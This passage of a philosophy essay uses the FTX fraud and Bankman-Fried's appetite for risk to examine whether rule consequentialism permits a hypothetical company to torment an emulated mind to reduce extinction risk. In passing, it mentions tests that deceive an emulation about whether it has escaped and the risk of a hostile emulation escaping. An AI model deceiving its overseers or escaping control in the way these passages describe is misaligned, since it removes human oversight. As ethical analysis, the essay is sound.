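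The committee could give an advocate for the subjects a veto. Because of the unilateralist's curse, a single veto will sometimes block a programme that would have done more good than harm, so a consequentialist has to compare the two kinds of mistake. Wrongly approving the programme causes ten billion years of suffering, while wrongly blocking it loses an expected 3 × 10⁴⁸ life-years if the future is as large as Bostrom's highest estimate. A committee that reconsidered the veto for each programme would therefore abolish it as soon as the advocate used it, unless its members believed that tormenting emulations makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

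## The FTX collapse and the warnings of effective altruists

The company and its committees are hypothetical, but effective altruists have faced a real case in which a prominent member of their movement took enormous risks at other people's expense. In 2019, Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money and traded cryptocurrencies. He also controlled Alameda Research, a firm that traded them for its own profit.

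On 2 November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a digital token that FTX had issued. Four days later, the head of the rival exchange Binance announced that he would sell his company's FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but Alameda had already spent much of the money. FTX stopped withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

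Bankman-Fried had repeatedly told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from its own money. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, he had told colleagues to change FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts. He used the deposits to repay Alameda's lenders, make investments, buy real estate and donate to politicians of both parties. The Department of Justice says he stole over $8 billion from customers and defrauded investors of $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders of $1.3 billion. A Manhattan jury convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

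Bankman-Fried's ties to effective altruism went back about ten years. As a student, he told William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, that he wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more good by "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job and donating much of the income. In February 2022, Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for longtermist projects, including research on AI safety, and by September it had committed about $160 million. Nick Beckstead, co-author of the paper about the devil's 50,000 trades, ran the fund, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. They and the rest of the team resigned the day before the bankruptcy.

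### The case in late 2026

Bankman-Fried is still trying to overturn his conviction. Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026, and in June a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the verdict and sentence. Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) quotes the judges calling the evidence against him "conservatively stated, robust". In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and it will probably decide later this year. He has also asked President Trump for a pardon. Trump said in January that he did not plan to grant one, and in July the Senate passed a resolution opposing clemency, according to Keely's *Senate Unanimously Opposes SBF's Quest For Clemency* (2026). Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* gives his projected release date as 2044.

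Bankman-Fried's main argument concerns consequences. According to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026), he claims that FTX and Alameda always had enough assets to repay customers, and that customers have now received their money back with substantial interest. Some of his investments did well after the collapse, especially a stake in the AI company Anthropic. But the bankruptcy plan based repayments on each account's value in November 2022, so customers who held bitcoin missed a large rise in its price.

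The appeals court regarded the later gains as irrelevant. As White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, the Supreme Court ruled in a separate 2025 case that someone who lies to get another person's money commits fraud even without intending to leave the victim poorer. In this respect American fraud law resembles a side constraint, because a profitable outcome does not excuse the lie.

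### Double or nothing with the Earth

In March 2022, eight months before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried on his podcast and asked whether he would keep playing an imaginary game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything.

Bankman-Fried said yes, provided each new Earth was in a separate universe, because otherwise people might have settled the second planet anyway. Cowen objected that he would end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

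| Bets made | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 50 | about 2 in a quadrillion | about a quadrillion | 2.69 |

The chance of surviving ten bets is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. But each bet raises the expected value by 2%, so someone maximising expected value would keep playing, as they would with the devil in Beckstead and Thomas's story. The devil's offers are much better, so a person could refuse Cowen's game and still be a fanatic in the philosophical sense.

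Bankman-Fried had taken a similar view of money. On Twitter in December 2020, he discussed a gambler with $100,000 and one chance to make a bet that has a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets, recommends about $10,000. He wrote that he would probably stake about $50,000, because an extra dollar was worth almost as much to him when he was rich as when he was poor. That attitude is reasonable for someone who plans to give the money away, since a charity can use the ten-billionth dollar nearly as well as the first. It is a bad attitude toward customers' savings, because losing their savings would hurt most people far more than doubling them would help.

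### Ellison's testimony

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried, testified against him in October 2023 after pleading guilty. She said he called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism did not work, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would create the most utility. She said that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal over time. She also recalled him saying that he would flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as the world would be more than twice as good if he won.

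In June 2022, when crypto prices had fallen and lenders wanted their money back, Ellison prepared seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet for one lender. She told the jury that Bankman-Fried chose the version that best hid how much Alameda had borrowed from FTX's customers.

If her account is accurate, he had considered and rejected the sophisticated consequentialist argument for keeping such rules, and thought he should break them whenever he estimated that this would do more good.

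### Why his motives remain uncertain

We can't infer from this testimony that moral philosophy caused the fraud. Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame Bankman-Fried for her own bad behaviour. Even if she quoted him accurately, people often adopt a theory because it excuses what they already want to do.

Bankman-Fried's words after the collapse are ambiguous. In messages that November, Kelsey Piper of Vox asked him whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, and he answered that it was a lot of it, though not all. Many readers took him to mean that he had never cared about effective altruism. In the comments on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Eden Lin points out that Piper had just reminded Bankman-Fried of an earlier conversation in which he had rejected doing unethical things for the greater good. Lin thinks Bankman-Fried was admitting only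 that this rejection was insincere, which is compatible with being a convinced utilitarian. Other commenters think he was talking about reputation, because he went on to rank people by whether they won and whether they looked clean. A spokesperson later told the New Yorker that he had always believed deeply in effective altruism.

People who followed the case closely also disagree about Bankman-Fried's motives. The prosecutors said that he wanted power and influence. No BS Bitcoin's *Sam Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison for Fraud* quotes Kaplan as saying at sentencing that Bankman-Fried knew what he was doing was criminal and regretted only "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". MacAskill doubts both that the fraud was a long-planned con and that it was a calculated gamble for the greater good. He told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2024 that a con artist would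 be unlikely to seek out regulators and journalists, and that the fraud made no sense as a calculated decision. He blames hubris and an unusual appetite for risk, and draws on Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor who interviewed convicted executives and found that they had rarely weighed costs against benefits.

The fraud may also have an ordinary explanation. By June 2022, telling the truth would probably have ruined both FTX and Alameda, and people in that position often hide their losses and gamble on recovering them. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, did this in the 1990s, acting in his own interest, and destroyed Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks.

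The verdict does not settle why Bankman-Fried committed fraud, since the jury only had to decide whether he deliberately deceived people. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that he had spent ten years around effective altruism and knew its warnings against breaking ordinary moral rules, but did not take them seriously. This holds whether he was a sincere utilitarian or a cynic. If MacAskill is right that Bankman-Fried never really did the calculation, better arithmetic would not have stopped him, though a firm habit of not touching customers' money might have.

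### What MacAskill said, and what he had said before

MacAskill responded on Twitter on the day of the bankruptcy, before the facts were clear. He wrote that if FTX had misused customers' money, the people responsible had entirely abandoned the principles of effective altruism. He said that a clear-thinking effective altruist should "strongly oppose" the idea that the ends justify the means, and that anyone who thought they were the exception was fooling themselves. He also wrote that he would be ashamed if the goodwill Bankman-Fried had gained from effective altruism had helped launder a fraud. He added that he had probably been wrong to regard worries about the misuse of the movement's ideas as speculative.

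To show that this was not a new position, he cited four earlier texts.

- In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, MacAskill had written that calculations in favour of harmful acts are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when that would have the best outcome.
- In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord had warned that people feel licensed to do whatever it takes when something immensely important is at stake, and that one person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause.
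- The Centre for Effective Altruism's guiding principles included honesty and trustworthiness, on the grounds that doing good depends on trust and cooperation.
- Karnofsky's essay had argued that maximising is perilous.

Three of these four texts argue from consequences. Ord worries about damage to the cause, the Centre about trust, and Karnofsky about maximising the wrong thing. A reader who thinks he can keep a secret, or who is sure what the right goal is, may think these warnings don't apply to him. Only MacAskill's claim that harming people may be wrong even when it has the best outcome would apply to someone who fully trusted his own calculations, and MacAskill says only that it is plausible.

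Daily Nous doubts that MacAskill believes even that, since any good philosopher can think of counterexamples. The post accepts that effective altruists may consistently respect side constraints, but argues that the movement in practice follows "something utilitarian-like" and that nobody should be surprised when its members depart from ordinary morality. The movement grew out of Peter Singer's utilitarian writing on famine, so it sounded odd for its leaders to reject ends-justify-means reasoning outright.

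MacAskill can point out that he wrote about constraints before he needed to distance himself from Bankman-Fried, since the 2021 version of his paper with Greaves already made an exception for serious side constraints. But that paper also contains the critics' best evidence, because one of its examples of a rule that gives way to high stakes is the rule against lying, and Bankman-Fried's crimes consisted largely of lies. Greaves and MacAskill would presumably answer that lying to save a friend's life is very different from lying to customers to get their savings. That is surely right, but readers have to work out where the line falls between a rule that gives way and a constraint that does not.

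### Whether longtermism was to blame

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, had predicted trouble of this kind. In essays from 2021, Torres argued that people who believe in a future of astronomical value and reason like utilitarians can justify almost anything that seems to help bring that future about. Torres compared longtermists to earlier utopians who had accepted terrible means. After the collapse, Torres presented Bankman-Fried as an example of the danger.

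Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, also thinks that longtermism is a dangerous ideology and not just a good idea taken too far. She had objected to effective altruism in general because its followers claim to add up welfare from a detached standpoint. She thinks they overlook what they owe to the particular people in front of them, who matter even less once trillions of future people are added to the sum.

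Singer expressed a similar fear in 2021, when he warned against treating extinction risk as humanity's overriding concern and noted that Lenin and Stalin had used the promise of communism to justify their crimes. He added that he was not accusing any current longtermist of being willing to commit atrocities.

MacAskill replies that longtermism was not the cause, because someone could justify the same extreme behaviour by pointing to problems that exist today. A rough calculation supports him. At about $4,000 a life, $8 billion spent on bednets would save two million people, and a naive consequentialist could use that to justify fraud without appealing to the far future.

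Astronomical stakes also don't make the gamble itself look wiser. Suppose that a donor who has promised $10.5 billion to charity steals $8 billion more to give away. Charities gain $8 billion if nobody finds out and lose $10.5 billion if somebody does. Even ignoring the customers, the theft raises the expected amount given only if the chance of exposure is below 43%. This threshold is the same whether a dollar buys bednets or safety research, as long as each further dollar does equal good, because the value of a dollar multiplies the gain and the loss equally.

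The size of the future does change how much the customers count. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, spending on AI safety saves a future life for about a dollar, so $8 billion would save eight billion lives in expectation, compared with two million if it were spent on malaria. The customers' losses then look 4,000 times smaller relative to the lives saved. Torres and Crary are therefore right that longtermist calculations give the victims less weight, though the malaria calculation already gave them very little.

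As a causal claim, the criticism rests on one case. Thousands of people have pledged a tenth of their income to effective charities, and nearly all of them live law-abiding lives. Frauds as big as Bernard Madoff's have happened without being motivated by moral philosophy. But Torres's claim is also about what the theory permits, and the number of honest longtermists doesn't show that, because a person can hold a theory that permits fraud and never commit it, whether from lack of opportunity or from decency.

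### What the movement changed

The main changes by 2026 concern organisations and money. Many of the movement's central charities, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, had belonged to one legal body, Effective Ventures. Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It then replaced most of its leaders and started to break up so that its projects could become independent. MacAskill gave up his governance roles and has said the movement should be less centralised. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, now calls itself Coefficient Giving and works with a wider range of donors.

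Effective Ventures also hired a law firm, which found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. This does not answer the complaint about earlier warnings. Many of Alameda's early staff, including a co-founder, had left in 2018, partly because of concerns about Bankman-Fried's business ethics, and Time magazine reported in 2023 that they had warned leading effective altruists about him. A group of effective altruists who reviewed possible reforms recommended better policies on whistleblowing and conflicts of interest, but it had no power to impose them.

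These reforms would help the movement notice a dishonest donor sooner, but they do not settle when, if ever, an enormous expected benefit justifies harming someone. MacAskill told Harris that FTX had not made him reconsider effective altruism's principles. He said the strongest criticism of longtermism he had met since his book came out was that the danger from AI may be so close that people have reason to care about it without considering the far future. In 2025 he urged effective altruists to work on the transition to advanced AI, and listed the welfare and rights of digital minds among the neglected problems. So the movement now has members who worry about subjects like Emma, as well as members who might fund the research.

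### From customers to emulated subjects

Bankman-Fried deceived the public, broke the law and escaped outside scrutiny. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had managed Enron after its collapse, said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. A company doing research on emulations could avoid these faults by publishing its plans, obtaining a licence and submitting to inspection. Much of what effective altruists said after FTX collapsed concerned honesty, law and trust, so it would not count against such a company.

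The subjects, however, are worse off than FTX's customers in almost every respect. Unlike the customers, who chose to deposit their money, Emma never chose to exist in a laboratory. Customers could also sue, and a bankruptcy court could sell FTX's investments to repay them, but nobody can repay ten billion years of misery. OpenMind might claim to have made Emma whole by restoring her from a copy saved before the tests, so that she remembers nothing of them, but that would be more like deleting the record of a debt than repaying it. Even if the company dealt honestly with the public, its research would still depend on lying to Emma about whether she had escaped.

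The calculations also differ, which weakens MacAskill's defence of longtermism when we apply it to emulations. A naive consequentialist could justify stealing deposits by the lives the money could save today. The same reasoning can't justify the emulation programme in the worked example if its subjects count morally, because its gain can exceed the harm only if we include the value of future lives. Torres is therefore right that the justification in this case depends on astronomical value.

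Being more cautious about risk than Bankman-Fried was in the Cowen interview would also not be enough to rule out the company's harmful programme. Under the risk-weighted rule with a power of 1.5, a 51% chance of two Earths is worth 0.73 of an Earth, so a person who follows the rule refuses Cowen's first bet. The same person would still choose the programme if humanity could have a long future. Someone can therefore find Bankman-Fried's answer insane and still approve of tormenting Emma, because the programme makes the world's survival more likely, whereas his game puts it at risk.

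Of the effective altruists' warnings, MacAskill's appeal to common-sense moral constraints applies best to emulated minds, but it needs an extra premise. People already agreed that an exchange should not spend its customers' deposits, so Bankman-Fried broke a clear rule. Common sense also forbids torture, but people formed that rule about humans and animals, whose pain they could see. Effective altruists who want to use the rule to stop the programme would first have to persuade people that it covers a mind running on a computer.

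## Rule consequentialism and its exception for disasters

Common sense has no settled rule about emulations, but rule consequentialism offers a method for working out which rule people ought to have. It holds that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) traces the idea to the philosopher George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that we should frame rules for the good of mankind but let the rules themselves guide our actions.

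Rule consequentialism goes further than Hare's advice to follow simple principles most of the time. Suppose an engineer at OpenMind refuses to torment Emma, even though the torment would have done more good than harm. Act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own results, have to say the engineer acted wrongly, even if they had advised her to follow a rule against torment. Rule consequentialists say she acted rightly, provided that the best code of rules forbids the torment.

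### How Hooker chooses a code

The philosopher Brad Hooker set out the leading modern version of rule consequentialism in his book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). Driver's 2002 review, which has the same title, credits him with avoiding some of the problems of earlier versions. Hooker holds that an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would produce the most expected well-being if nearly everyone in each new generation internalised it. Well-being counts for somewhat more when it goes to the worst off. People internalise a rule when it shapes their motives and habits.

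Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that a moral code is harder to teach and learn if it has many rules, if the rules are complicated, or if they go against people's inclinations. This difficulty counts against a code. Past a certain point it outweighs the benefit of further refinement, so the best code is fairly short. It forbids physically hurting people, stealing, breaking promises and lying. It also requires people to take special care of their children and friends, and to do good for others in general.

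The ban on hurting people is valuable partly because people rely on it. If others might attack us whenever they had convinced themselves that it was for the best, we would spend much of our time and money protecting ourselves and would rarely cooperate. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers disagree about this, and Peter Singer and David Lewis thought people would still trust each other in that situation. But the best code would probably include the ban, because people make mistakes when they calculate in their own favour.

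Hooker does not discuss emulations, but his reasoning seems to cover them. Their suffering counts when we compare codes, and it gets extra weight because subjects like Emma are among the worst off. Hooker also argues that the best code gives parents lasting responsibility for their children because children need someone to take it. The same argument may give OpenMind a duty to Emma, who depends on it more completely than any child depends on a parent.

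The effort needed to teach a rule counts, in one respect, against a ban on hurting emulations. Rules that permit what people are already inclined to do are easy to teach. Few people feel much natural sympathy for a program on a distant server, so a permission to hurt emulations would take little teaching, while teachers would have to work hard to instil a ban.

### The rule that overrides the others

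Following rules strictly can have absurd results in emergencies, such as letting somebody die to keep a minor promise. Hooker therefore includes a rule that requires people to prevent disasters and overrides the other rules. It does not require them to do as much good as possible, so they may break a promise to save a life, but not to get slightly better results.

On Hooker's view, how bad a disaster must be to justify breaking a rule depends on the rule. Woollard (2022) defends this claim in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*. If the threshold were the same for every rule, one person's death would either never count as a disaster, so you could not break a promise to save a life, or always count as one, so you could cut off one person's legs to save another. Inflicting ten billion subjective years of torment would be an extraordinarily serious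 breach, so only an enormous disaster could justify it.

Human extinction seems to qualify as a disaster. Hooker usually limits how much the code can require people to give up, but Woollard notes that Hooker leaves room for extreme self-sacrifice if it is the only way to save a significant proportion of humanity. That exception concerns what people must give up themselves, whereas the company would be sacrificing someone else. The usual limit doesn't protect Emma either. Hooker bases it on how hard it is to get people to make sacrifices for strangers, and it is much easier to get them to sacrifice a stranger for their own benefit.

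This revives an old objection to consequentialism, in which a sheriff can save many lives by sacrificing an innocent person. Lawlor (2004), in *Hooker's ideal code and the sacrifice problem*, grants that Hooker's theory appears able to avoid this result and examines whether it does. The disaster rule is an obvious reason to doubt that it does.

The company still has to show that its programme prevents a disaster. In Hooker's example, the rule permits lying only when nothing else would prevent a disaster. The programme in the worked example cuts a 5% risk by three in a million, and harmless research also cuts that risk.

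It is hard to say exactly when a contribution becomes too small. Woollard discusses Leonard Kahn's puzzle, in which a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should lie to save them, or to save 7,999,999 people, and so on, and no single step seems to turn a disaster into something less. (Woollard thinks that one tortured Londoner would justify the lie, so the puzzle works better if John has to cut off Harriet's finger.) She argues that people would struggle to internalise an exact cut-off because they could not see why one victim more or less should matter so much. The best code would therefore leave some cases without a definite answer. We could construct a similar series for Emma, from a programme that would certainly save humanity to one that makes a difference of three in a million.

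Kahn's own answer is that an outcome counts as a disaster if letting everyone break the rule to prevent it would do more good than forbidding them to. Woollard objects that he leaves out the burden of teaching the code, but she agrees that a disaster, in this sense, is whatever the best code treats as one. We therefore have to find out which code is best before we can use the disaster rule to decide whether a small cut in the risk of extinction justifies tormenting Emma.

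### Astronomical stakes and the choice of code

Hooker ranks codes by expected value, so the size of the future affects the ranking. Two codes could be identical except that one always forbids tormenting emulations and the other permits it when necessary to reduce existential risk. The difference in their value would come from what people would do because of the exception.

Suppose that 1,000 programmes like the one in the worked example claim the exception, but only one is right to do so. That programme cuts existential risk by three in a million, and the other 999 achieve nothing. Each causes 10¹⁰ subjective years of harm, so all 1,000 together cause 10¹³ years.

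| Future if humanity survives | Life-years at stake | Harm from 1,000 programmes | Expected gain from the one that is right | Better code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹² | Ban |
| 8 billion people on Earth for a billion years | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10¹³ | Exception |
| Bostrom's emulated future | 10⁵⁴ | 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁴⁸ | Exception |

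With a billion people on Earth, the ban comes out ahead by more than three to one, although for the same future the single programme came out ahead by 300 to one. Hooker gives an example with a similar structure, in which one way of making decisions leads to 990 of the best possible acts and ten disasters, and another leads to 1,000 acts that are each slightly worse than the best. The second may produce more good overall.

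This works only if mistakes do enough harm. With a billion people on Earth, the exception is worth having if more than one claim in 300 is right. With today's population, the exception already does better than the ban by more than two to one. The ban would come out ahead again if the subjects' suffering counted five times as much, a factor that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to illustrate priority for the worst off. But with 10⁵⁴ life-years at stake, the exception does better if more than one claim in 3 × 10³⁸ is right, and no plausible extra weight for the subjects' suffering would change that.

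So rule consequentialism does not escape the argument from the stakes, because the same multiplication that supported the harmful programme also supports the code that permits it.

The exception ranks first because of people who may live millions of years from now, but it would be easy to teach even if people could not learn to care about the far future, a possibility Woollard mentions. A code that required them to care about it would then be very hard to teach. The exception need not mention the far future, because people already want to prevent extinction, which would kill them and their children.

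### If mistaken programmes add to the danger

The table assumes that the 999 mistaken programmes do nothing except hurt their subjects. But badly run ones could also raise existential risk, for example by letting a hostile emulation escape. If each mistaken programme raises existential risk by an average of *r*, the exception is worth

(0.000003 − 999 × *r*) × *V* − 10¹³

where *V* is the number of life-years at stake. If *r* is more than about three in a billion, the part in brackets is negative and the ban wins however large the future is. In fact, a larger future then makes the exception worse.

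Even a 1% chance that a mistaken programme causes an accident that raises existential risk by three in ten million would be enough to reach this threshold. However, a programme that falls short of its claims may still do some good. If the 999 programmes lowered the risk by three in a billion each, the exception's gain would double. The choice between the codes could therefore depend on whether an effect far too small to measure is positive or negative.

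Comparing how the money could be spent gives a clearer answer. At $100 million each, 1,000 programmes cost $100 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, every $100 million of harmless safety work cuts existential risk by one in a million. If 0.3% of the $100 billion would otherwise have gone to harmless work, the exception loses as much safety as its one good programme provides. If all of it would have, and each dollar kept doing as much good, the exception loses more than 300 times as much as it gains. The size of the future again makes no difference, because it scales the loss and the gain equally.

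Returns on safety spending would fall long before it reached $100 billion, so the factor of 300 is too high. But they would have to fall a very long way before 1,000 programmes, only one of them useful, were the better purchase. The company could correctly object that some investors will pay for a saleable emulation but not for safety research. A code meant to reduce existential risk could still require these investors to fund some harmless safety work before selling the emulation.

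### Whether the best code must be simple

A defender of the ban can argue that an exception makes the code harder to learn. This argument seems powerful at first, because every new generation has to learn the code, so the effort of teaching it grows with the number of future people. In the example, the exception gains three millionths of the value of the future. Three millionths of a hundred-year life is about 2.6 hours. If learning the exception takes every future person longer than that, the simpler code is better, whether there are 10¹⁶ people or 10⁵².

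But not all future people would have to spend time learning the exception. Woollard quotes a later version of Hooker's definition, which leaves out the generations that come after any development that makes complicated codes much easier to teach. Emulation would be such a development, since a company could copy a mind that already knows the code. If only today's 8 billion people each spent 2.6 hours learning the exception, the total would be about 2.4 million life-years, which is negligible compared with the gain. The exception can also be short and easy to remember, as in "Never torment anyone, except to prevent human extinction", and only people who run emulations would need to know the details.

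Hooker also thinks that moral rules should be suitable for everyone to know openly, which makes a secret programme like OpenMind's impossible to defend. If the code were public, the tests would also be less reliable, since every emulation, not just one that had heard rumours, would have reason to suspect a trap. This would make the tests less beneficial, but that hardly matters if the future is astronomically large. However, emulations that knew the code allowed people to torment them might also see humans as enemies. Their hostility would increase existential risk, which could make a ban on tormenting them the better rule however large the future is.

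Public rules also change as people use them. Hooker's theory is one of the refined versions of consequentialism that, according to a complaint in Daily Nous, rarely spread outside universities. People may similarly remember that the code permits torment to save the world but forget the conditions.

### Abuse of the exception

The figure of 1,000 claims is only an assumption, and an exception would encourage people to make more such claims. If the exception attracted 10,000 programmes and still only one was right, the harm would be 10¹⁴ subjective years, and the ban would have better consequences even if 8 billion people lived on Earth for a billion years. A company could even create the danger it then cites, a point Bradley and Saad make about self-defence. OpenMind can hardly claim that it must destroy copies of Emma because they are dangerous, since it chose to create them knowing the danger.

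Woollard's discussion of exact cut-offs suggests that the code should draw a hard line where many people face the same temptation. A motorway speed limit is arbitrary, since driving at 71 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than at 70, but it is useful because many drivers are tempted to go too fast and the police need to treat them consistently. She thinks John's case is different because few people face a choice like his, so nobody needs an exact number. Companies selling emulations would resemble the drivers, because many of them would face the same temptation repeatedly and each would have a financial reason to judge its own case generously.

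A ceiling on value can also keep very large estimates from overriding the ban. With a ceiling of 10¹⁷ life-years, the gain from the single programme was nearly 30 times the harm, counting the harm in full. The exception gains at most 3 × 10¹¹ life-years, about a thirtieth of the harm from 1,000 programmes. Bounded value therefore supports a ban more easily than it supports refusing any one programme, though it still has its other odd results.

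### What a commitment is worth

The company could also bind itself before it knows the result of any particular calculation. Some consequentialists do this by imagining, when they consider an act, that choosing it would make everyone know they are the kind of person who would do it. Someone tempted to reveal a friend's secret then has to consider that the friend would never have confided in them.

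To apply this test to Emma, the company would have to imagine that volunteers, staff, regulators and rivals had known about its methods all along. Many volunteers would have refused to have their brains scanned, so the programme might never have started. The test also removes the benefit of secrecy. With a 0.1% chance of discovery, a scandal had to drive away $200 billion of harmless safety work to cancel the programme's advantage. If the company treats discovery as certain, a loss of $200 million is enough.

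The pretence is less artificial than it sounds, because people react more strongly to wrongdoing that usually stays hidden. When they discover a case that had only a 5% chance of coming to light, they may infer that there are many others. Their reaction could be up to ten times as strong as to a case with a 50% chance of discovery, and if it were ten times as strong, the expected damage would be the same in both cases.

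However, the test only counts bad effects that come from people knowing. If the public does not care about emulations, the company can imagine that everyone knows and still decide to go ahead. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different doubt. We trust someone who hates lying more than someone who worries about being known as a liar, and we may likewise be suspicious of people who keep their integrity only because it is useful. The essay argues that consequentialists should change themselves so that they really do have side constraints.

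For a longtermist, if such a change stopped the one programme that was right, the expected loss would be three millionths of the future's value. The change would be worthwhile only if it lowered existential risk by more than that in other ways, such as by slowing the race to build emulations, which Bradley and Saad think the plea about rivals encourages. Suppose a firm commitment by the leading companies had a one in 1,000 chance of lowering existential risk from 5% to 4%. The expected gain would be ten millionths of the future's value, more than three times what the exception gains, so the commitment would be better however large the future was.

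The commitment could also increase the risk if only careful companies kept it and reckless ones took the lead. Hooker discusses a general version of this problem, in which the best code requires people to follow a burdensome rule even when others ignore it and following it does no good. The philosopher Derek Parfit replied that the best code would also include a rule against making sacrifices that do no good. That rule would not excuse the company, because each programme it refuses to run spares that programme's subjects ten billion years of harm, whatever its rivals do.

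### Rule worship

If rules matter because of their consequences, it seems irrational to keep one when you know that breaking it would do more good. J. J. C. Smart called keeping it rule worship. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, describes a related objection, that the theory allows acts that do not maximise well-being although it is tacitly committed to maximising it. *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* (2007) presents the objection as a dilemma: Hooker's theory is either inconsistent or collapses into act consequentialism. A code would collapse if it gained a new exception every time breaking a rule did more good.

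Hooker replies that his argument for the theory does not assume that we should maximise anything. He begins with our considered judgements about right and wrong, for example that we should usually keep promises but may break them to save a life, and looks for an impartial principle that fits them. He thinks rule consequentialism fits best. Rajczi agrees that this defeats the most common forms of the objection.

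But this reply makes it harder for Hooker to accept a code that permits tormenting Emma. Someone who starts from the aim of maximising well-being can treat this permission as a surprising discovery, but Hooker's theory depends on having implications that we can accept on reflection. If we are more confident that tormenting Emma is wrong than that his theory is true, the permission is evidence against the theory.

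Hooker could avoid this problem by ranking codes differently. He describes the philosopher David Copp's view that morality exists so that members of a society can live together with little conflict, meet their needs and cooperate. On that view, the best code is the one that best achieves these aims, and 10⁵⁴ possible life-years in other galaxies have little bearing on which code that is. Hooker shares this view of what morality is for, but he still ranks codes by expected value. Ranking them by Copp's aims would protect Emma only if she counted as a member of society. Otherwise, the members might live together peacefully while harming her.

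Whether a company that respects the ban is worshipping a rule also depends on what it knows. All 1,000 companies think they are the exception. If there will be a billion people on Earth for a billion years, a company that knows only that one of them is right should expect to gain 3 × 10⁹ life-years and cause 10¹⁰ of harm. It then has a good reason to follow the ban and is not worshipping a rule. If 10⁵⁴ life-years are at stake, it should expect to gain 3 × 10⁴⁵. Following the ban is then rule worship, unless programmes like this one crowd out harmless research or make a catastrophe more likely.

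### A ban or a narrow exception

An exception could require companies to get a licence from a public body instead of letting them judge their own cases. Suppose the body approves 90% of correct claims and 10% of mistaken ones, which is about 101 of the 1,000 claims. The approved programmes would cause about 10¹² subjective years of harm, and their expected gain with a billion people on Earth would be 2.7 × 10¹² life-years. This narrow exception therefore does better than the ban, even in the case where an open exception did worse.

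The licence also makes the exception safer. With it, the ban does better regardless of the size of the future only if mistaken programmes raise existential risk by an average of at least 27 in a billion, nine times the previous threshold. But crowding out harmless research is still a serious problem. The approved programmes cost about $10 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, spending that on harmless research would cut risk by about 100 in a million, compared with 2.7 in a million from the exception. The exception would match harmless research only if such research were about 37 times less productive than they estimate, or if almost none of the money would otherwise have gone to it.

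The body could sensibly refuse every licence until the best harmless projects had all the money they could use, but its members would then have to judge how much good the next dollar of harmless research would do. Companies would pay experts to say that it would do very little, and the prospect of a licence would give them a reason to show that humane methods don't work. An absolute ban avoids that argument and gives companies a reason to look for humane methods.

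On these estimates the ban is the better code. An astronomical future does not reverse that, because the two codes differ in how much they cut existential risk. The case for the ban would weaken if the exception's benefit were much larger. Suppose governments had already halted AI development, and the one programme that was right would cut existential risk by ten percentage points instead of three in a million. Even without a licensing body, the exception would then reduce existential risk by 100 times as much as harmless research costing the same $100 billion. With a billion people on Earth for a billion years, its benefit would be 10,000 times the harm. A rule consequentialist who believed those figures would have to support the exception.

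Anyone invoking the disaster exception to justify tormenting emulations would first need evidence that the benefit depended on the torment and not just on having emulations. If well-treated emulations could do the same work, the best code would permit making emulations but forbid tormenting them.
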